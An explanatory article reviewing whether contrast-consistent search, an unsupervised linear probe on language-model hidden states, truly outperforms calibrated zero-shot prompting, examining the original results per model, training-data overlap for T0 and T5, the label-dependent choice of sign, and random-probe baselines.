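# Do unsupervised consistency probes beat zero-shot prompting?

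## What are the two accuracies being compared, and how is each one measured?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) answers yes-no questions from a language model's internal computations instead of its text output. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, on numbers the model computes while processing a question, without using correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS and reported an average accuracy about 4 percentage points above that of the same models under zero-shot prompting, which means asking a model directly, with no worked examples in the prompt. The two accuracies are the share of questions that a model's output gets right and the share that a probe on the same model gets right.

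A probe that beats prompting would be useful because a language model's output can repeat human errors. The model learns to predict text that people wrote, so a good imitator will reproduce their common misconceptions. Further training on human ratings doesn't obviously help, since it can reward errors that the raters miss. If a probe recovers more correct answers from a model's internals than the output contains, that suggests the model represents more than its output shows. If the probe also needs no labels, the approach might still work on questions whose answers people cannot check.

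*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) later defined this idea formally. A model has hidden knowledge when some score computed from its internals ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any score computed from its output probabilities does. The paper found such a gap in all three models it tested. The relative gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 57% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and 40% on average across those two and Mistral-7B-Instruct. This supports the premise behind CCS, that a model's internals contain knowledge a probe could find. But the probe in this study was trained on labelled answers, so the result leaves open whether a probe trained without labels can find that knowledge or beat zero-shot prompting.

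### Hidden states, probes and three types of model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, mixing in information from other tokens. That vector is the token's hidden state (or activation) at that layer. After the last layer, a final step converts hidden states into probabilities for words.

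A probe takes one of these vectors as input and outputs a guess about some property of the text, while the model itself stays unchanged. The probes here are mostly linear, which means they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given hidden state lies. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that using a linear probe assumes the model represents the property along such a direction.

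The original study used six models of three types. Encoder-only models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) learn by filling in blanked-out words and do not write text. Each token's hidden state can draw on words both before and after it. Autoregressive models (GPT-J) learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it, so a hidden state can draw only on earlier text. Encoder-decoder models (T5, UnifiedQA and T0) have an encoder that processes the input in both directions and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time.

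### The zero-shot answer

A prompt template, which is a fixed wording with slots for the question and the candidate answer, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a prompt. The model then assigns a log probability to each of the two labels, "Yes" and "No". If these are −0.9 for "Yes" and −2.8 for "No" (probabilities of about 41% and 6%), the zero-shot answer is "Yes" because it has the higher score. The method ignores the remaining probability, which goes to other continuations.

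Some labels run to several tokens, and a product of many probabilities shrinks with length. Burns and colleagues therefore average the log probability over the tokens of the label. For a prompt $q$ and a label $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The score of "Yes" is $l_+$, and the score of "No" is $l_-$. The uncalibrated rule is to answer "Yes" whenever $l_+ > l_-$. In the example, the difference is 1.9.

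This rule can fail because a model can lean towards one label whatever the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented this bias in OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 favoured words that are common in the training text, so on a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When "N/A" replaced the review in a sentiment prompt, it still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Such a bias can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model separates the cases well. For one sentiment prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 made GPT-3 94% accurate.

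Calibration is the attempt to correct for this lean without using labels. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from content-free inputs such as "N/A". Burns and colleagues used a simpler variant: they answered "Yes" only when

$$l_+ > l_- + \gamma,$$

and chose the threshold $\gamma$ so that half of all predictions came out as each label. This makes sense only if about half the correct answers really are "Yes", which they ensured by balancing their datasets.

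For example, if four of eight questions have a difference $l_+ - l_-$ above 1.3 and the other four have one below it, $\gamma = 1.3$ balances the predictions.

| Question | $l_+ - l_-$ | Correct answer | Zero-shot | Calibrated ($\gamma = 1.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is ice frozen water? | 2.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are cats mammals? | 1.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
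| Are whales fish? | 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is 17 a prime number? | 1.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0.6 | No | Yes | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.2 | No | Yes | No |
| Is the Sun a planet? | −0.8 | No | No | No |

The uncalibrated rule answers "Yes" to seven of the eight questions and gets five right, or 62.5%. The calibrated rule gets six right, or 75%. It corrects the answers on Sydney and the sum but gets the prime number wrong. Calibration changes the threshold but not the order of the questions, so no threshold can get both the whales and the prime number right. Calibration also may not find the best threshold. Here, a threshold of 1.7 would have given seven correct answers, but nobody could have chosen it without knowing the answers.

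In the original study, calibration raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, and the reported gain for CCS is relative to that calibrated accuracy.

Encoder-only models cannot easily answer a prompt without fine-tuning, so Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other. They then used the probability of "implies" minus the probability of "contradicts" in place of the difference between label scores. For these two models, "zero-shot" therefore means no training on the test tasks. The baseline still benefited from supervised training on a related task, and the probes ran on the same fine-tuned models.

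### The probe's answer

CCS starts from the same question but includes an answer in the text. The model separately processes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which form a contrast pair, written $x^+$ and $x^-$. Exactly one of the two must be true, but nobody has to know which.

For each text, the method records the hidden state of the last token, by default in the last layer. In an autoregressive model, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire text, including the answer. For encoder-decoder models, the researchers used hidden states from whichever side generally gave the lower training loss, which can be computed without labels. For T5 and UnifiedQA, they fed the question and answer together to the encoder and used the encoder's hidden states. For T0, they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder, and used the decoder's hidden states,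 because the encoder's would be the same for both answers.

We write $\phi(x)$ for the recorded vector. The two texts in a contrast pair differ most obviously in whether they are true and in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". A probe could rely on the final word instead of the truth, giving probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". Those probabilities are confident and add up to one within each pair, but the probe would answer "Yes" to every question.

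To block this, CCS computes the mean hidden state of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and the mean of all the "No" texts, $\mu^-$, and subtracts each from its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

Suppose one number in the vector were always 5 after "Yes" and always −5 after "No". After the subtraction it is 0 in both groups, so the probe can't use it. A number that tracks truth still varies within each group, because each group contains both true and false texts. In the first version of their paper, Burns and colleagues say this centring matters for CCS to work at all. They also rescale the vectors, which they describe as less essential.

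Centring removes only the average difference between the groups. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be the knowledge researchers were looking for.

The probe then maps each centred vector to a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

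Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

So far nothing tells the probe what to look for. In place of labels, CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to one. The consistency loss penalises departures from this:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2.$$

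On its own this objective has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one, and it answers nothing. The confidence loss is there to rule that out:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The confidence term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The CCS loss is the sum of this term and the consistency term, averaged over all contrast pairs.

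Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, and the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The losses for other outputs on the same pair are listed below.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
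| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term cannot work alone either, because a probe that labels every text false would satisfy it completely, as the row with zeros for both texts shows.

The confidence term does more than block the constant 0.5. In experiments on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, Schouten and Bloem dropped the term and excluded the constant solution by other means, and accuracy stayed far below that of ordinary CCS. They concluded that the term also steers the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. They ran no zero-shot baseline, so their results help explain how the probe works but don't show whether it beats zero-shot prompting.

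Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that lower the loss. A number called the random seed sets the starting weights, so different seeds can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

To answer a question, the trained probe combines its two probabilities. Both $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ estimate the chance that the answer is "Yes", and since they rarely agree exactly, CCS takes their average:

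$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big).$$

For the cats example, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85$. That is above 0.5, so the answer would be "Yes" if a high number meant "true", but we can't assume that it does.

### Which group is the true one?

One can't, because nothing in the loss mentions truth. Take a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 to a contrast pair, and reverse the sign of every weight and of the constant. It now gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.01 either way, yet every answer has flipped. CCS sorts the questions into two groups without saying which group is the "Yes" group, and this is its sign ambiguity. (If the probabilities don't quite add up to one, the original loss treats the mirror images slightly differently, but that depends on whether the sum falls above or below one and has nothing to do with truth.)

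Burns and colleagues sketch a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and whichever group that statement lands in is the false one. This method requires the model to handle such joined statements, and they did not use it in their evaluation. Instead, they scored each probe twice, once with each group taken as true, and kept the higher accuracy, which uses the correct answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call this step truth-disambiguation.

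*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) notes that CCS probes train without supervision, but measuring their accuracy requires the correct answers. The original CCS study split each dataset at random, using 60% of the questions to train the probe and 40% for testing. Accuracy is the share of test questions answered correctly, and the reported figures are averages over each dataset's prompt templates, of which there were about nine per dataset.

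### Reference points on the same hidden states

The supervised ceiling is the accuracy of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained with the correct labels on the centred hidden states of both members of each pair. It serves as an upper reference for judging the accuracy of CCS. A low ceiling would mean that a linear classifier cannot easily get the answers from these hidden states even with labels, and CCS could hardly do better without them.

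Burns and colleagues also introduced a simpler classifier that needs no labels, the top-principal-component method (CRC-TPC). It subtracts one centred hidden state in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then splits the questions by whether their differences fall above or below zero along that direction. Unlike CCS, it has no consistency loss or random starting weights, but it has the same sign ambiguity.

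The lower reference is the random-probe floor, which Farquhar and colleagues adopted from earlier work. It is the accuracy of a probe whose weights stay at their random starting values, scored the same way as CCS. Such a probe has learned nothing from the data, so only accuracy above this floor can count as a result of training.

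## How large was the original gain, and which models produced it?

CCS answered an average of 71.2% of the test questions correctly across five models, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. Most of this 4-point gain comes from one model, T5, whose own answers were only a little better than guessing.

### The questions and the models

The questions came from ten existing datasets. IMDB and Amazon contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG News and DBpedia-14 contain texts to sort by topic. The task in RTE is to decide whether one text implies another, and in QNLI, whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. COPA involves choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, and Story Cloze the more likely ending of a short story. BoolQ consists of yes-no questions about a passage. PIQA tests physical common sense with a choice between two solutions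 to a practical problem.

CCS can only choose between two answers, so for the topic datasets Burns and colleagues paired each text's correct topic with a wrong one drawn at random and asked which fitted. This makes the task easier than choosing among all the topics, for both the probe and zero-shot prompting.

The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset except COPA, which has only 500. They kept 40% for testing, a total of 3,800 questions. They formatted each question with every prompt template for its dataset, from 5 templates for QNLI to 13 for IMDB. By default, they trained a separate probe for each model-dataset pair, using all of the dataset's templates together.

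The six models came out between 2019 and 2021, so the results describe a much earlier generation of language models than today's.

### The gain, model by model

Burns and colleagues report the accuracies below, in per cent, averaged over datasets and templates. The last column subtracts calibrated zero-shot from CCS.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
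| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| **Mean of these five** | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | +4.0 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |

The mean gain is

$$\frac{-2.2 + 2.2 + 5.7 + 12.7 + 1.7}{5} = \frac{20.1}{5} \approx 4.0.$$

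T5 accounts for 12.7 of the 20.1 points gained across the five models, or 63%. The other four gain 7.4 points in total, a mean of about 1.9 each. The median gain across all five models is DeBERTa's 2.2 points.

GPT-J accounts for another 28% of the total gain. RoBERTa, DeBERTa and UnifiedQA together account for the remaining 1.7 points, an average of about 0.6 each. CCS helped most on the two models with the lowest calibrated zero-shot accuracies, T5 (58.8%) and GPT-J (56.0%). Guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa doesn't fit this pattern, since its zero-shot accuracy was also fairly low and CCS did even worse.

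CCS's mean gain over uncalibrated zero-shot answers is 8.4 points, and calibrating those answers removes about half of it. The supervised ceiling is on average 16.5 points above calibrated zero-shot. CCS closed about a quarter of that gap, and CRC-TPC, the simpler unsupervised classifier, closed slightly less. On T5, CCS closed about half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also trained a single probe per model on all ten datasets together. This barely changed the mean accuracy, which they give as 71.5%, but it moved the individual results:

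| Model | Gain, one probe per dataset | Gain, one probe for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| DeBERTa | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-J | +5.7 | +6.1 |
| T5 | +12.7 | +13.9 |
| UnifiedQA | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| T0 | −12.9 | −5.7 |

With joint training, the median gain is 4.4 points, again excluding T0, which is twice the earlier figure. With only five models, one choice about training can move the median that much. The dependence on T5 is more stable. T5 accounts for 66% of the gain under joint training, and the other four models again gain a little under 2 points on average.

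### Why were T5's own answers so weak?

T5's supervised ceiling is 84.6%, close to DeBERTa's 86.1%, yet its calibrated zero-shot accuracy is 17.5 points lower than DeBERTa's. A linear classifier can therefore get many answers from T5's hidden states that T5 doesn't give when prompted. One possible reason is that T5 had never learned to respond to prompts of that form.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They put a short label in front of each input to tell the model which task to perform. For example, when the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, the input began with the name of the dataset, followed by the two sentences, marked "premise" and "hypothesis". The correct output was a fixed word such as "entailment". The templates that Burns and colleagues list contain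 no such labels and mostly ask ordinary questions, such as whether a review is positive or negative.

T5's initial training was even further from question answering. The model had to restore pieces missing from a text, outputting only those pieces. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that this differs from answering natural prompts, so they built T0 from a version of T5 that had received extra training as an ordinary language model.

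Even that version was close to chance on three of the datasets that Burns and colleagues later used. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned it on many other tasks, all written as natural-language prompts. Their main T0 model did far better on the same three datasets, none of which was in its training data. The figures are mean percentage accuracies over templates.

| Dataset | T5 with extra language-model training | T0 |
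|---|---|---|
| RTE | 53.0 | 80.8 |
| COPA | 54.9 | 90.0 |
| Story Cloze | 48.2 | 92.4 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, because Sanh and colleagues didn't calibrate the answers or average log probabilities over the tokens of a label. But the scores show how poorly a T5 model can do on natural prompts before being trained to answer them.

The original experiment tested both T5 and UnifiedQA, which Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) made by training T5 on eight question-answering datasets, with plain-text inputs and no task labels. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy is 21.6 points higher for UnifiedQA than for T5, while CCS accuracy is 10.6 points higher and the supervised ceiling is only 5.2 points higher. The gain from CCS therefore falls from 12.7 points for T5 to 1.7 for UnifiedQA. Training on questions and answers is associated with a much larger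 improvement in the outputs than in what a linear classifier can extract from the hidden states.

Unfamiliar prompts therefore probably explain a good part of T5's low zero-shot score. This is an inference, since Burns and colleagues report no run of T5 with its own task labels. UnifiedQA and T0 could also have learned skills in training that T5 lacked, besides getting used to the format.

T5's 12.7-point gain is still valid, because on the same prompts the probe recovered many more correct answers than the outputs contained. CCS is meant to exploit that kind of gap. But T5's gain is a poor guide to how much CCS would add to a model that can already answer questions, and UnifiedQA's 1.7-point gain is closer to that case.

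### T0 and the datasets the models had already seen

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the mean because, by their count, its training had covered nine of the ten datasets, including some of their test questions. A model that has learned from the correct answers has an unfair advantage in a zero-shot comparison. Including T0 would cut the mean gain to

$$\frac{20.1 - 12.9}{6} = 1.2 \text{ points.}$$

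According to the published descriptions of T0, the overlap is fewer than nine datasets. Sanh and colleagues list the training data for three main variants, T0, T0+ and T0++, and BigScience, the research project behind the models, gives matching lists in its model card. The table below compares these lists with the datasets named in the T5 and UnifiedQA papers.

| Dataset | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 variants trained on it |
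|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | No | No | All three |
| Amazon | No | No | All three |
| AG News | No | No | All three |
| DBpedia-14 | No | No | All three |
| PIQA | No | No | T0+, T0++ |
| BoolQ | Possibly | Yes | T0++ |
| COPA | Possibly | No | T0++ |
| QNLI | Possibly | No | Not listed |
| RTE | Possibly | No | None |
| Story Cloze | No | No | None |

The overlap is four datasets for T0, five for T0+ and seven for T0++. Burns and colleagues don't say which variant they used, but none of the three has an overlap of nine datasets.

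Leaving T0 out is still reasonable with an overlap of four datasets. Burns and colleagues adapted most of their templates from the collection Sanh and colleagues assembled for T0. So on the datasets in its training mixture, T0 had probably been trained on correct answers to prompts worded much like the test prompts, which is about the most favourable condition a zero-shot baseline could have.

The overlap explains T0's high zero-shot accuracy but not the probe's poor result. A linear classifier trained on T0's hidden states with correct labels reached 90.5%, the same as T0's calibrated zero-shot accuracy, so CCS had almost no room to beat zero-shot prompting. But CCS reached only 77.6%, 12.9 points below that classifier, so its unsupervised training often failed to find information that the hidden states contained.

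Training one probe on all ten datasets recovered much of this shortfall, bringing T0 to 84.8%. With joint training, including T0 would lower the mean gain from 4.2 points to about 2.6, a smaller drop than with separate probes. Neither 1.2 nor 2.6 is a better estimate than the original 4.0, because both include a baseline trained on the answers. A fairer test would compare the two methods only on RTE, Story Cloze and QNLI, which appear in none of T0's training lists. The published averages for T0 combine all ten datasets, so they don't allow that comparison.

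The other two members of the T5 family had some exposure, but less. Burns and colleagues note that UnifiedQA had trained on BoolQ. They don't expect this to matter much, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. If training on BoolQ had raised UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy on that dataset by 10 points more than the probe's, the model's average gain would be 1 point too low, and the five-model mean only 0.2 points too low. The seven other datasets that Khashabi and colleagues trained it on are not in the test, although one of them, SQuAD, is the source of the questions and paragraphs in QNLI. A successor model did train on PIQA, according to *UnifiedQA-v2* (2022), but Burns and colleagues cite the original 2020 model.

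T5's exposure to the labels is harder to judge. Raffel and colleagues used BoolQ, COPA, QNLI and RTE as labelled tasks when they developed and tested T5. A copy trained on those tasks would have seen their labels, but a copy trained only to restore missing text would not. Burns and colleagues discuss the training exposure of T0 and UnifiedQA but don't mention T5's. UnifiedQA started from a T5 model, so it would also have inherited any exposure that model had.

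This exposure, if T5 had it, could have favoured CCS. Training with task labels might make the correct answers easy to read from the hidden states without teaching the model to answer differently worded questions, so the probe would benefit more than the zero-shot baseline. No experiment here tests this, and at most four of the ten datasets could contribute to any such effect.

### How certain is the 4-point figure?

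The original results table reports the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt templates. Averaged over the five models, it is 6.1 points for calibrated zero-shot and 3.2 for CCS. These figures don't directly measure the uncertainty of the 4-point difference in accuracy, and Burns and colleagues give no interval for it.

In an appendix, they do estimate the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of questions. With 3,800 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy is at most about

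$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{3800}} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8 percentage points. They conclude that the difference between 71.2% and 67.2% is statistically significant at the 0.00001 level. Their test treats the zero-shot accuracy as exact, although it comes from the same sample of questions. If we give it an independent error of the same size, the standard error of the difference rises to about 1.1 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 6 points. So an unlucky draw of questions is not a plausible explanation for the whole gain on these five models.

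Having more questions doesn't help predict the gain on a sixth model. The gains on the five models range from −2.2 to +12.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6. If the five models were a random sample of language models, a conventional 95% interval for the average gain would run from about −3 to +11 points. But the researchers chose the models, and the five results aren't fully independent because UnifiedQA is a further-trained T5. The number of wins is also inconclusive. CCS won on four of the five models, and a fair coin gives at least four heads in five tosses 19% of the time.

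In the published figures, only GPT-J and T5 show a clear advantage for the probe, and both had calibrated zero-shot accuracies below 60%. Each accuracy in the table comes from the same 3,800 questions, so the rough error of 1.1 points also applies to each model's gain, and a gain must exceed about 2.2 points to be distinguishable from error. RoBERTa's −2.2 and DeBERTa's +2.2 are borderline, and UnifiedQA's +1.7 is too small. This threshold is deliberately coarse, and a question-by-question comparison could well be more precise.

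## Did the original scoring favour either side?

The scoring gave the probe a clear advantage by using the correct answers to decide which of its two groups counted as "Yes". Zero-shot prompting got no such help, because its answers are already the words "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues made several other choices that needed no labels but could still shift accuracy by a point or two, which is enough to matter when the median gain is 2.2 points and the mean is 4.0.

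| What the method could use | Side | Needs test labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The higher of two accuracies, one for each sign | Probe | Yes |
| The run with the lowest loss out of ten | Probe | No |
| Encoder or decoder hidden states, chosen by loss | Probe | No |
| Subtraction of the two group means | Probe | No, but works best with balanced classes |
| A threshold that balances the predictions | Zero-shot | No, but assumes balanced classes |

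### The choices that need no labels

Calibration relies on balanced datasets, which looks like a favour to the baseline. But the probe gets much the same benefit from centring. As *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* shows, the rule for putting a question in the "Yes" group simplifies to

$$\theta^\top\big(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\big) > 0.$$

Centring makes the left-hand side average zero over the questions used to compute the means, so the probe's threshold is the mean of its scores. Calibration instead sets the zero-shot threshold at the median score. If the classes are balanced, both are sensible places to divide the questions.

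Both calibration and centring on the mean could fail when the classes are unbalanced. If 80% of the correct answers were "Yes", a calibrated model would still answer "Yes" only half the time and could get at most 70% right. Centring on the mean is a little more robust, because the mean still falls between two well-separated groups of unequal size. The original study used balanced datasets, so neither side gains much over the other here, and calibrated zero-shot is the fair baseline.

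Keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten is also legitimate, since anyone using CCS could do the same without labels. How much this helps CCS depends on how much the runs differ and whether runs with lower loss tend to be more accurate.

Burns and colleagues report 82.1% for UnifiedQA with the encoder's hidden states and 81.0% with the decoder's. This difference of about 1 point accounts for most of UnifiedQA's 1.7-point gain, but it changes the five-model mean by only 0.2 points.

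Loss may not be a reliable guide to this choice. Fry and colleagues found the opposite order for UnifiedQA on five datasets, where the encoder scored 68.6% and the decoder 83.1%. On BoolQ, the encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident than the decoder probe's, but it got 52.3% right and the decoder probe got 97.8%. They did not rerun the zero-shot baseline, so these figures concern only the probe.

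The default of using the last layer worked against CCS, which did better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA.

### What is the choice of sign worth?

Suppose a classifier answers 400 test questions by tossing a coin. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 10, so its accuracy typically misses 50% by a couple of points in one direction or the other. Taking the higher of the two accuracies turns every miss into a gain:

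$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A, 1-A)\big] \approx 0.5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \times 0.025 \approx 0.52.$$

The coin therefore scores about 52% on average. A probe that is right 44% of the time gets a score of 56%.

The bonus from chance alone shrinks quickly as the probe improves. It is about 0.6 points for a probe with a true accuracy of 52%, and less than 0.1 points at 55%. It can therefore inflate results on datasets where CCS barely beat chance, but it has practically no effect on an accuracy of 80%.

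The score also depends on how many times the sign is chosen. Burns and colleagues say they took the higher accuracy for "a given test set", which could mean a whole dataset or each prompt template separately. If a probe is 60% right on half the templates and 40% right on the other half, choosing the sign separately for each template gives it 60%, while choosing once for the whole dataset gives it 50%.

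*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a stricter procedure that fixes the probe's sign on a separate labelled validation set. A useless probe would then average 50% on the test questions. This procedure still uses labels, but it prevents chance patterns in the test set from raising the score.

Giving zero-shot prompting the same allowance would most help models with accuracy close to 50%, which here means GPT-J and T5. We can roughly estimate the gain by assuming that accuracies vary normally across templates, with the published standard deviations, and that each template gets its own sign. If every dataset has the model's average accuracy, the allowance adds about 0.6 points for GPT-J and 0.4 for T5. In a deliberately extreme case, where eight datasets average 50% and the other two account for all of the model's margin above 50%, it adds about 3.3 points for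 GPT-J and 3.9 for T5.

Without information about the sign, though, CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is "Yes". Even if it separates the answers with 80% accuracy, guessing the sign gives an expected accuracy of 50%. For a probe that separates them with 71% accuracy, 25 labelled questions would identify the right sign about 99% of the time. At GPT-J's 61.7%, it would take about 100. But the method would then no longer be fully unsupervised, and a fair baseline could use the same labelled questions, for example to choose a better threshold.

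### Can we find the sign without labels?

Burns and colleagues proposed a conjunction method, which joins one statement from each group with "and". The group that the combined statement is assigned to is the false one. Joining the statements with "or" identifies the true group instead. The original paper reports no test of either version.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) say in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* that they used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Their abstract gives no accuracy for the method, so we can't tell from it how often the method picks the right sign.

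*CCS on compound sentences* provides indirect evidence from experiments on Llama 2 70B (2023) and Llama 3 70B (2024), using questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. For both models, probes trained on simple statements scored about 76% on simple statements and 75% on statements joined with "and". On statements joined with "or", they scored only 64% for Llama 2 and 61% for Llama 3, compared with 56% and 55% for random probes.

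An accuracy of 75% on conjunctions should be enough to find the right sign. If errors are independent, the probe would put about 66% of the conjunctions built from statements in different groups in the false group, so a majority vote over 100 of them would almost always give the right sign. But this works only if the probe puts true conjunctions in the same group as true simple statements, and the accuracies don't show whether it does.

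Centring also creates a practical problem when nearly all the conjunctions are false, because subtracting their own mean removes what marks them as false. The researcher would have to centre them with means from a balanced set of statements. The experiments on Llama used balanced sets, so they avoided this problem but did not solve it. They also included no zero-shot baseline, so they are evidence about the conjunction method but not about the 4-point gain.

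### How well do untrained probes do?

Random guessing is too low a baseline for CCS. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) scored CCS probes at their random starting weights, before any training. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, ran ten random seeds per experiment, and kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Random probes averaged 75% on some of these easy datasets. CCS still did clearly better, and a single UnifiedQA probe trained across all the selected datasets reached about 92%.

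Collin Burns, the original study's first author, replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% would cut errors by a factor of five. He agreed that future studies should compare against random probes, but doubted that random probes would score so high on most models and datasets.

Fry and colleagues measured the floor on more models. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over five datasets. GPT-Neo is an autoregressive model from 2021.

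| Model | Random probes | CCS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | +5.0 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | +20.2 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | −0.9 |
| **Mean** | 63.9 | 71.1 | +7.2 |

These results support both Roger and Burns. The mean floor is well above 50%, but lower than the 75% on Roger's easy datasets. On GPT-Neo, training the probe didn't help.

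Random directions do well because contrast pairs and centring remove much of the variation unrelated to which answer is correct. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels most of the question's content. Centring removes the average effect of the words "Yes" and "No". On an easy dataset, much of the remaining variation can reflect which answer is correct.

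A simple model shows how this produces a high floor. Write the difference for question $i$ as

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = s_i m + e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", $m$ is the direction that separates the two cases, and $e_i$ is everything else. A random probe picks up a little of $m$ and a little of $e_i$. In a space with thousands of dimensions both contributions are small, but accuracy depends only on their ratio. If $e_i$ is normally distributed and spread evenly over many directions, the average accuracy after choosing the better sign is

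$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(k),$$

where $k^2$ is the variance due to the correct answer divided by all the other variance.

| Share of variance due to the correct answer | Average accuracy of random probes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 85% |

Random probes can average 75% accuracy when the correct answer accounts for half the variance. The whole rise above 50% depends on the choice of sign, because for every random direction that is 75% accurate, the opposite direction is equally likely and 25% accurate.

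This symmetry also affects how we read other random-probe tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether random directions could tell evaluation prompts from ordinary user conversations in six models. The directions scored about 0.5 on AUROC, the chance that a random example of one class ranks above a random example of the other. Random directions should average 0.5 if nobody chooses their sign, even when many of them carry information. But the individual scores also stayed close to 0.5, which suggests that each direction carried little information. Random probes therefore don't always score well on hidden states, and contrast pairs probably contribute a lot to the high random scores seen with CCS.

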